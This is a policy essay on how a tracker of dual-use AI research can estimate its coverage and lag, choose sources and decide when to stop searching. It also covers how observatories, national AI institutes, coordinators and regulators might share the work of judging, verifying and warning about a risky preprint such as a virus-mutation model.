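This gives 199 for the example. Their variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 172 to 226, so joint coverage could be anywhere from 67% to 88%. A tracker should publish that range along with the 76% estimate.

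A tracker should count only the relevant items from its two searches, because comparing raw results would mostly measure how much irrelevant material it collects. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013) tested the method on a review in critical care medicine and estimated that their search had found only 15% of the potentially available database records but 79% of the articles that belonged in the review.

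Missed matches make the estimated total too high. Titles can change repeatedly, and Lin and colleagues cite a preprint with a different title in each of its four versions. If the tester fails to recognise five of the 48 shared items, the overlap falls to 43 and the estimate rises to 223. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* guards against this by matching records in three ways, then using capture-recapture to estimate how many matches all three missed.

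A cut-off list of results causes the same problem. *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews* describes a search with 4,310 results, of which Google Scholar would show only the first 1,000. Those contained 17% of the records that a similar search found in Web of Science. The full list might have contained 73%, assuming the matches were evenly spread through the results.

### When the two searches are not independent

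Suppose both searches in the invented example rely heavily on arXiv and share 60 items instead of 48. Together they now find fewer different items, only 140. But the estimated total falls to 160, so the first search seems to cover 75% and the two together 88%. If the true total is still 200, the first search covers only 60% and the two together 70%.

The estimate is too high when the two searches cover mostly different material. If one search is mainly in English and the other mainly in Chinese, they might share only ten items, and the estimated total would be an absurd 960.

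Using different sources doesn't fully solve the problem, because any search finds prominent work more easily. One solution is to make a separate estimate for each kind of venue. In another invented example, the true total is again 200, but half the items are much harder to find.

| Where items appeared | True total | First search | Second search | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | 100 | 90 | 70 | 63 | 100 |
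| Repositories and model hubs | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| All together | 200 | 120 | 80 | 66 | 145 |

The two separate estimates add up to the right total, while a single calculation for all the items falls short by more than a quarter. But the estimate for repositories depends on only three shared items, and a fourth would have cut it from 100 to 75. The tracker would have to search the repositories more thoroughly before relying on that estimate.

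With three or more searches, statisticians can model the dependence directly, though the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews that researchers analysed with two models each to estimate the number of missing articles. The estimates were 82 and 127 for the first review and 140 and 188 for the second. A tracker that publishes only one such estimate is probably understating its uncertainty.

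No overlap method can detect research that neither search could reach. If companies have withheld another 50 relevant papers, those papers don't change A, B or the overlap. The first example would still give an estimate of 200, although the true total is 250 and the two searches cover 61% of it, not 76%. The estimate therefore covers only research the searches could reach, and a tracker should describe it that way.

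### Results from medicine and scholarly databases

Capture-recapture has given encouraging results for narrow medical topics. Spoor and colleagues searched one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, for clinical trials, once through a database and once by reading the issues. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews in surgery* applied the method to a review of how to measure the quality of trauma care. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) applied it to a search of four databases for trials of tools that help doctors manage osteoporosis.

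| Study | Relevant items found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | 158 | 160 | 99% |
| Surgery review | 40 | 43 | 93% |
| Kastner and colleagues | 42 | 49 | 86% |
| Lane and colleagues | 38 | 48 | 79% |

Kastner and colleagues themselves report 81% for the databases, perhaps because a few of the 42 articles came from elsewhere. A tracker of dual-use research shouldn't expect results this good, because medical trials have fairly standard descriptions and mostly appear in journals. Even so, the share found was lowest for the review that covered the most varied kinds of study.

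Estimates for whole databases are much less certain. *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web* (Khabsa and Giles, 2014) compared Google Scholar with Microsoft Academic Search. Khabsa and Giles couldn't copy either database, so they chose 150 well-cited papers and collected the documents that each service listed as citing them. Microsoft's service listed 41.8% of the citing documents that Google Scholar listed. Dividing Microsoft's 47.8 million English documents by 0.418 gave an estimated total of 114 million, of which Google Scholar had about 87%. They call the total a lower bound, because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other.

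*About the size of Google Scholar* (Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues, 2014) points out several weaknesses in this estimate. Google Scholar didn't index files over 5 MB, which excluded many theses, and the sample contained ten papers per field regardless of the field's size. The size of Microsoft's database was also unclear. One Microsoft page gave 39.85 million documents in 2014, which would lower the estimated total from 114 million to about 93 million. Google Scholar's estimated share would still be 87%, because it depends only on the overlap.

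### An audit of AI research

The closest example for AI is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which searched OpenAlex for papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The search terms included "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", so the search could miss a paper whose title and abstract mention only "a conversational assistant".

To estimate how many relevant papers their search had missed, they identified 132,899 other OpenAlex records on two related topics and had a language model classify a random sample of 9,379. The model classified 336 (3.6%) as relevant, which implies about 4,760 missed papers in the whole pool. The original search had found 7,138 papers for the same topics and period, or about 60% of the total.

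This method has a big advantage over capture-recapture because it doesn't need two independent searches. But it covers only papers that OpenAlex holds under those two topics, so the search's coverage of all such research is probably below 60%. The confidence interval of 57% to 63% doesn't account for any mistakes the language model made.

The missing papers were similar in most respects to those the search found, so the gap may not matter much for studying general trends. But it would matter a great deal to someone looking for a particular dangerous result.

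The audit's first search also missed records because OpenAlex's interface capped the results at 76,940. An uncapped search found 35,363 more, or 31% of the final set. A tracker can detect a cap like this by comparing the number of records it downloads with the number the index reports.

Gringras and Salahshoor built their collection for one study, not as a continuing tracker. ETO and Epoch AI run continuing trackers, but they describe their coverage gaps mainly in words. It is unclear whether any continuing tracker has published a comparable audit.

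### Measuring lag by source

Lag is better measured on all the relevant items from a coverage test, including the missing ones, because a tracker's own records leave out everything it never collected. The tester finds the date each item first became public and the date, if any, it entered the tracker, then groups the items by where they first appeared. Items should be old enough that late records have had time to arrive. The numbers below are invented and cover only items at least 180 days old.

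| First appeared on | Items | Collected within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | 50 | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| Company sites | 20 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Repositories and model hubs | 30 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 68 | 80 |

The median lag for all 100 items is under a week, but half the items from repositories and hubs were still missing after six months. If the tester ignored those missing items, the median for repositories and hubs would be under 30 days. The tracker should therefore publish the whole table.

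Even well-kept indexes can contain unusable or misleading dates. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) excluded 136 of 11,851 records because they had no usable publication date. Gringras and Salahshoor found a paper dated November 2026 in a March 2026 copy of OpenAlex, which would give a lag of minus eight months. The tester should use the date of the earliest public copy. If that date is uncertain, the tester should record the earliest and latest possible dates rather than guess a date between them.

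A tracker should also treat older material separately. When it starts monitoring a model hub, it may load three years of uploads in one afternoon. It should leave those items out of the lag figures because they don't show how fast it will find new ones.

### Keeping monthly counts comparable

Every new source makes the monthly totals harder to compare. Suppose a tracker collects 90 relevant items from ten sources in March. In April it adds two sources and collects 110 items, 86 of them from the original ten. The total rises by 22% even though the original sources yielded 4% fewer relevant items.

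The solution is to measure trends with a fixed panel of sources. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) propose this for a different purpose, looking for signs of AI-assisted writing in government documents. Their plan is a monthly analysis with selection rules registered in advance and stable baselines. Their pilot covered 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, with 2021 as the baseline year. It gave every source equal weight in the national averages so that the busiest ones couldn't dominate. Some sources had very few documents, though. The White House science office supplied only five for 2026, up to late April, which is too few for a useful monthly figure.

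Before starting to count, a research tracker should write down the panel's sources, search terms and filter version, how to count several versions of one result, and what to do if a source closes. Otherwise, someone may add a source because it had a striking month, and the trend will partly reflect that choice.

To allow for late records, the tracker should count each month's items after the same delay, for example March's at the end of June and April's at the end of July.

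A fixed panel slowly goes out of date because it leaves out new laboratories. The tracker could revise it once a year and run the old and new panels together for a few months, so readers can see how much of any jump comes from the revision. For warnings, the tracker should always use everything it collects.

### Choosing the next source

The tests tell a tracker where its gaps are, and it can then use them to close those gaps:

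1. Write down the watch-list entry, the period, and the largest share of relevant items that the tracker is prepared to miss.
2. Run the tests and group the missing items by where they first appeared.
3. Try each promising source for a few hours, counting only relevant items that the tracker didn't already have.
4. Add the source that yields the most new relevant items per hour.
5. Test again with a new reference list and a new pair of searches, and repeat from step 2 until the estimated share of missing items is small enough.

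Step 5 needs new tests because the tracker will have added the items that the old tests found. It would get a perfect score on the old tests even if its coverage of everything else had hardly changed.

An invented trial of four sources shows why step 3 counts only new items.

| Source | Hours | Relevant items | New relevant items | New items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | 5 | 12 | 10 | 2.0 |
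| Company sites | 6 | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Chinese-language catalogues | 10 | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Another preprint index | 4 | 30 | 2 | 0.5 |

The preprint index has by far the most relevant items, but the tracker already has nearly all of them. The model hub is the best source to add first. Three of the nine new items from company sites are announcements of models on the hub, so once the hub is added, the yield from company sites falls to 1.0 new items per hour. The Chinese catalogues should therefore come next.

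Keeping the necessary log takes little extra work. In *LOCATE*, a study of medical reviews that researchers update continually, one reviewer logged each month how many records each search retrieved and how many the team screened, read in full and included. A tracker can use these counts to calculate how many records someone has to read to find one relevant item. It should also log the hours spent maintaining each source and assessing its items, because a forum thread can take much longer to assess than an abstract.

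Ranking sources by yield per hour favours those with many minor items. One working exploit could matter more than ten slightly modified protein models, so an expert should look at what each trial found before the tracker chooses among sources. It would also be sensible to reserve perhaps a tenth of search time for low-yield sources, where an occasional find may be serious.

### When to stop

A tracker should decide what share of missed items it will accept before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to stop as soon as the figures look respectable. It should compare that limit with the upper end of the confidence interval. In the first capture-recapture example, the two searches missed an estimated 24% of the items, with an interval of 12% to 33%, so even a tracker with a limit of 30% would have to continue.

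Adding sources can also raise the estimated total. Suppose the tracker in that example adds the model hub and the Chinese catalogues and now has 190 items. The new sources contain research that the earlier searches couldn't have reached, and a new test raises the estimated total from 200 to 230. The tracker's coverage is therefore about 83%, rather than the 95% it would be using the old total.

There isn't much evidence on which stopping rule works best. *How much searching is enough?* (Booth, 2010) identified eight methods for deciding when to stop a literature search, including all three tests described here, and found very little formal evaluation of their strengths and weaknesses. Kastner and colleagues likewise wanted more studies before judging capture-recapture as a stopping rule. A tracker that stops at 83% should therefore publish the estimate with its interval, the date of the test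 and a list of the places it didn't search.

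## Dividing the work among institutions

A tracker with excellent coverage makes no difference if its findings never reach anyone who could reduce the danger. Collecting and sorting papers are only the first two of six tasks. An expert has to judge whether a paper is serious, and someone has to verify that the method works, for example by running the model. Then someone has to warn the people who can reduce the danger, and they have to act, perhaps by taking down model weights or fixing software.

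No kind of institution is good at all six. For instance, a body that can fine or prosecute researchers will struggle to get their candid help in judging a paper.

| Task | What it needs most | Who suits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Steady funding and access to many sources and languages | University and non-profit observatories |
| Sort | A public definition and published error rates | The same observatories |
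| Judge | Knowledge of the field and no commercial interest in the answer | Outside experts on call |
| Verify | Computing power, security and sometimes a laboratory | National AI institutes |
| Warn | The trust of both researchers and the people at risk | A coordinator with a confidential channel |
| Act | Control over the model, the software or the money | Authors, model hubs, software maintainers and, occasionally, regulators |

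### Preprint servers, journals, conferences and funders

A preprint server sees a paper before the public does, so it has a good chance of stopping a dangerous detail from spreading. But Sharma and colleagues note that bioRxiv screens papers quickly rather than assessing their risks in depth. Its dual-use policy, like those of journals, hasn't changed meaningfully since generative AI arrived. Sharma and colleagues take much of this from earlier reviews, so some servers may have tightened their checks since.

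Journals have more time but usually see the work later. From 2017 to 2019, several of them piloted a reporting checklist called MDAR, which gave authors a free-text box for disclosing any dual-use oversight. Authors weren't asked how anyone had assessed the risk, and they filled in the box only at publication, when they might already have posted a preprint.

A preprint server's refusal to post a paper achieves little on its own, because an author turned down by bioRxiv can put the paper on a personal site the same afternoon. Servers could help by telling a coordinator, in confidence, about any paper they decline on dual-use grounds. Since authors also submit their work in confidence, servers would have to disclose this practice in their terms.

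Conferences have many AI experts but few virologists. NeurIPS lets reviewers send a paper for a separate ethics review, which can catch an obvious problem. But about half of machine-learning authors have already posted their papers online by then.

Funders can ask questions before the research starts, and a grant condition has legal force, as in the new American policy on life-sciences research. However, fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern, according to Sharma and colleagues, and funders have no control over a project that someone can pay for out of pocket.

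In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that universities, funders, conferences and repositories should have a formal veto when they see a credible risk of military or abusive use. Their argument is short, and its only numbers come from a toy model. They say the veto would cover transfer and deployment but not publication, yet they also suggest delaying publication while someone assesses the risk. Publication and transfer are hard to separate for an open model, because publishing the weights transfers them to everyone.

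None of these bodies tracks the field as its main job. They check what comes to them, so they are useful sources for a tracker but cannot replace one.

### Observatories and AI companies

University and non-profit observatories do have the job of tracking research, though seldom dual-use research in particular. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) shows how an observatory can pass its findings to experts. It comes from the Georgetown centre that runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which groups papers that cite one another into clusters. Papers connected to the US Department of Defense appeared in 34,387 of 85,643 clusters. Probasco and Schoeberl kept the clusters where the department's papers were influential, other fields were citing the work heavily, and at least half the papers were about AI.

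That left a short list to discuss with AI researchers who knew the department. Probasco and Schoeberl had aimed for 20 clusters or fewer because they thought experts couldn't review more. This division of labour seems sensible, but the selection depends on citations, which a new preprint doesn't have. The papers in one cluster on the list, about aligning three-dimensional scans, were more than 11 years old on average. The method is better for planning a research budget than for giving a warning.

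Observatories also have no legal power, so they can't make a developer answer questions, and many depend on grants. Their independence does make them good at collecting and sorting research.

AI companies have the staff and computing power to test a new method within days, and many of their researchers already read the papers. But the companies have a stake in which papers are judged dangerous, because they may want to use a method themselves or see their rivals' work restricted. They should therefore help verify results but not make that judgment.

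### National institutes and intelligence agencies

The American institute is now called CAISSI and is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it will be industry's main contact in government, arrange voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. This closely follows the mandate that the US Department of Commerce gave the centre in 2025, when it was called CAISI, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

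These duties cover systems and standards and don't include searching the literature. The closest match is one of the focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March, tracking the AI competition between the United States and China. That could well involve reading Chinese papers, but the purpose would be to compare countries. The centre would be more useful for verification. NIST reports that in April the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, so it could presumably test a worrying open model without an agreement with the developer.

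Britain's AI Security Institute has similar strengths. It tests advanced models and researches safeguards, and its reports on trends in capabilities rest largely on its own tests. The national institutes also meet through an international network. According to NIST, CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. NIST lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Given those American aims, the network may not be the easiest place to agree on a shared list of dangerous research.

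Only intelligence agencies can compare a public paper with secret information. They could tell, for example, whether a harmless-looking model had come from a military laboratory. But they often can't explain their conclusions to the paper's authors, and academics may be reluctant to help them, so they are best placed to add evidence to a case that someone else has opened.

### The EU and the UN

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and monitors them for unforeseen risks. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that such a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. This gives scientists a formal route to a regulator with legal powers. The panel could use a paper as evidence, but alerts are for general-purpose models, so a small protein-design model would probably not qualify.

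The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research and report annually. The panel could help countries agree on what counts as dual-use research, but a yearly report is too slow for warnings about individual preprints.

### Three proposals for government monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, come closest to proposing a research tracker. They want governments to follow publications, test scores, computing costs, open code and the effects of deployed systems. For example, if papers on using AI to attack computers suddenly became more common, a government could spend more on defence against such attacks.

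In their plan, the government sets the aims and keeps the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. It can pay outsiders for tasks that need more expertise, such as reading papers to assess a breakthrough. They argue that the government's central role keeps the results relevant to policy and builds up skilled staff. They predict that if governments don't do the monitoring, companies will pay for monitoring that suits their own interests. Clark was working at Anthropic, an AI company, at the time.

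The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) applies the idea to Britain and relies more on legal powers. A government can require developers to report computing power or training data, whereas a private tracker such as Epoch AI depends on what developers choose to publish. Regulators for each sector would add context, as the medicines regulator, for example, already knows the companies that make diagnostic tools. A central body would deal with the developers of foundation models so that they didn't receive conflicting requests from several regulators.

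The main weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that Britain's powers largely stop at its borders while much of the leading research happens elsewhere. New programmes can also need more resources than planned. The institute cites a survey in which almost two-thirds of regulators said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed for a sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try products under supervision.

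The third proposal focuses on warnings. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as company staff, evaluators and independent researchers, discover dangerous capabilities in models. A coordinator receives, sorts and passes on their reports. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can act against the threat.

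They would put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because it was already receiving reports from AI developers. They also considered three alternatives:

- **The US AI Safety Institute**, CAISI's predecessor, had technical expertise and wasn't a regulator, so companies might have been more willing to talk to it.
- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency** already ran a system for sharing information about computer threats.
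- **An Energy Department technology office** had links to the national laboratories but very few staff.

If no government office were possible, an independent organisation such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the federal government, could take over.

The office would cost $8 million a year and have 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That budget seems reasonable for reports from five to ten companies, which Kraprayoon and colleagues expected to submit most of them at first. It would not cover unchecked papers. The hypothetical classifier in the earlier example flagged 2,156 of 100,000 papers, more than twice the office's maximum, so experts would have to remove the false alarms first.

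The reports would also leave out a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves or rivals might want them. This is sensible, but the office could then learn that a model helps to design viruses without learning which method made that possible.

| | Whittlestone and Clark | Ada Lovelace Institute | Kraprayoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Research, deployed systems and their effects | Mostly models, computing power and deployment | Dangerous capabilities of advanced models |
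| Who gathers the information | Government and its contractors | A central body and sector regulators | Finders inside and outside companies |
| Companies' private information | Mostly not sought | Voluntary at first, compulsory if necessary | Compulsory above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Would it find a worrying preprint? | Yes, if someone searches for the topic | Only if a regulator looks for it | Only if a finder reports it |

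The proposals complement each other fairly well. A tracker based on the first proposal could act as one of the finders in the third, and the second proposal would supply facts that papers leave out.

### What governments have adopted

The early-warning scheme depended partly on an executive order that Trump revoked seven months after the proposal came out. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested voluntary information-sharing agreements as an alternative.

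The United States has since adopted something similar for computer security. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, calls for a classified test of whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other security officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

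The order also provides for a clearinghouse to share information about software vulnerabilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the NSA's role significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The law firm also thinks the voluntary arrangements could become requirements in practice. IAPS, the think tank behind the early-warning scheme, pointed out that the order left open how the government would decide which systems to cover.

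All this covers advanced models and software flaws. A paper about a new flaw-finding tool doesn't describe a covered model and may not describe a flaw in any particular product, so it isn't clear that the clearinghouse would act on it.

Biology is further behind. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI. The White House's promised group on AI in biology could provide one, but its published description gives it no power to do so.

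Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes another kind of coordinator, a centre that would receive reports of flaws in AI systems and send them to everyone affected. This would be useful when one flaw affects many products, because telling the public too early could put all of them at risk. The centre could also handle some research papers, such as one describing a way round the safeguards of several models.

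### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material in civilian programmes isn't diverted to weapons, and its analysts routinely read scientific papers to help them do this. Scher thinks this practice "can cleanly adapt" to monitoring public AI research. Analysts may be able to read AI papers in much the same way, but much of the value of reading nuclear papers comes from the agency's ability to follow up by questioning governments and inspecting sites.

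Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to accept inspections. Many have also agreed to declare research connected with nuclear fuel. Analysts can compare a country's papers with its declarations. If an institute publishes on converting uranium but the country has declared no such work, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for an explanation and may be able to visit. In 2004, papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority helped the IAEA identify experiments that Egypt had failed to report.

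AI has no comparable treaty, so there are no declarations to check the papers against. An analyst may learn from a paper that a model can predict immune escape, but the paper doesn't contradict any promise, and nobody has a right to inspect the laboratory.

AI research also leaves less physical evidence. Nuclear work needs special materials and usually large facilities, whereas Scher considers the small groups of chips behind many AI innovations effectively undetectable. The AI field also produces far more papers, and general AI methods don't have a subject as distinctive as uranium enrichment.

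The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't by itself stop a country's programme, so Sahoo and colleagues overstate the precedent when they describe the agency as embodying veto power. Inspection rights can also go unused. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, with no right of refusal, but that nobody has ever invoked this provision.

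Some of the IAEA's practices would still be worth copying. It has permanent analysts who follow the same field for years, and it compares papers with other evidence. An AI tracker could, on a smaller scale, compare papers with developers' public statements. If a company stated in a system card that its model had learned nothing from viral sequences, but a paper by the same company described training the model on them, the tracker could ask the company about the discrepancy.

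### One preprint from posting to action

The $500 virus model described earlier, which predicts mutations that would help an animal virus bind to human cells, shows how the hand-offs might work. Suppose the university group is Belgian and posts the preprint and weights on the same day. The proposed deadlines below are counted from that day.

| Task | Who does it | Deadline | How the case could fail today |
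|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | bioRxiv | Before posting | The screener sees ordinary computational biology |
| Collect | Observatory | Day 1 | The observatory updates weekly, or its source is late |
| Sort | Observatory | Day 2 | It has no dual-use tag, and the abstract is about preparing for outbreaks |
| Judge | A virologist and an AI specialist | Day 4 | No expert has agreed to be on call |
| Verify | National AI institute | Day 11 | It is unclear which country's institute is responsible |
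| Warn | Coordinator | Day 12 | The existing channel is for software flaws |
| Act | Authors, model hub and DNA-synthesis companies | Day 14 | Nobody has to reply |

Today, the case would most likely end at the sorting stage. The paper would go into a database as another article on virology and AI, and nobody would know that a warning had failed. Failures at later stages are easier to notice because at least one person has already recognised the problem.

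Verification is the other step that institutions are likely to leave undone. The EU AI Office may have no role because the model isn't general-purpose. Since the paper is Belgian and the hub may be American, each institute could reasonably assume that another should do the testing. A coordinator could avoid this by giving the case to the first institute that accepts it, wherever the authors live.

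Even if everyone meets the deadlines, an open model that is downloaded 20 times a day will have been downloaded 280 times by day 14. If both experts think the risk is serious, they should contact the authors on day 4 and ask them to pause downloads for a week during testing, which would halve that number to 140. If the test shows that the model doesn't work, the authors will have lost a week of downloads.

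The most useful rule is that whoever passes on a case remains responsible for it until the next person accepts it in writing. If the institute hasn't accepted by the end of day 5, the observatory tries another and tells the coordinator. If the authors refuse to pause downloads, the coordinator can ask the model hub to do so under its own terms of use. A government should become involved only if both refuse and the experts still consider the danger serious.

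Kraprayoon and colleagues would send a case to the president and the National Security Council if it threatened hundreds or thousands of deaths. A threat on that scale would be clear from few preprints. But a coordinator needs to know which number to call before such a case arrives, and should know who can make decisions on a weekend.

The observatory should also hear how the case ended. If the virologist quickly dismissed the paper, the filter may need a new exclusion. If the model worked, the observatory should check whether it missed similar ones.

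### One central body or a network

A central body could give everyone one definition and one address for reports. It would notice if three weak reports from different places concerned the same method. It would also save authors from answering five agencies about one paper, the problem the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to avoid for developers of foundation models.

But everything then depends on one organisation's judgement and survival. If its definition excludes programs in code repositories, nobody else is looking for them. Political changes can also disrupt the organisation. The American institute has had three names since it began, and the order that required developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security lasted less than 15 months.

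A network can survive the loss of a member, and its members can search in their own languages and fields. A Japanese observatory will probably understand Japanese research better than an office in Washington. But members duplicate one another's work, and each may think someone else is handling an urgent case.

Whittlestone and Clark suggest a network of experts in government and universities, with a central team to coordinate them and combine their findings. This also seems the best arrangement for tracking dual-use research, provided the central team stays small. Several observatories would keep their own collections, outside experts would judge the papers, and the central team would log each case and follow up on late replies. If the central team closed, the observatories would still have the data and could pass urgent cases to one another.

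A few times a year, the team could test the network by sending an invented report about a harmless model through the normal channel and recording where it stalls. Participants should know that these drills happen, but not when.

### The objection from research freedom

Researchers have good reasons to worry about such a system. Even a polite question from an official about a virology paper may frighten its authors, and a young scientist could decide to work on something safer. A list of a few dangerous capabilities may grow to include research that a government merely dislikes. Delays can also do harm, since the virus model might help identify the next outbreak.

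Collecting and sorting public papers restricts nobody, which is the usual reply, but that reply becomes less convincing as a case moves towards action. A government office's request to pause downloads may be formally voluntary and still feel like an order, particularly if the same government funds the laboratory. The NSA's leading role in testing commercial models won't help such requests seem voluntary.

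Monitoring is better kept separate from enforcement. The observatory and its experts should have no power over grants, visas or prosecutions, and they should refer cases to the authorities only when those cases meet published criteria. Sahoo and colleagues want similar limits on the veto they propose, including thresholds set in advance, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. A tracker should also make any request to pause expire automatically after a set time unless someone gives new reasons for it.

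The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a democratic government has the legitimacy to decide which information is hazardous. Legitimacy may justify giving a government the final decision in an extreme case, but it doesn't mean officials will recognise a hazard or always act in good faith. Outside experts should still judge the research, and the coordinator should publish how many authors it contacted, how many pauses it requested and how many cases were false alarms.

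Authors and officials also have options between open release and suppression. Sharma and colleagues propose controlled access to high-risk methods alongside open summaries of the science. The Belgian group could publish its paper and test results while giving the weights only to laboratories that explain why they need them. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and researchers at less famous institutions might be denied access, so the group should publish its criteria and let applicants appeal. Controlled access is much easier to arrange before the weights go online.
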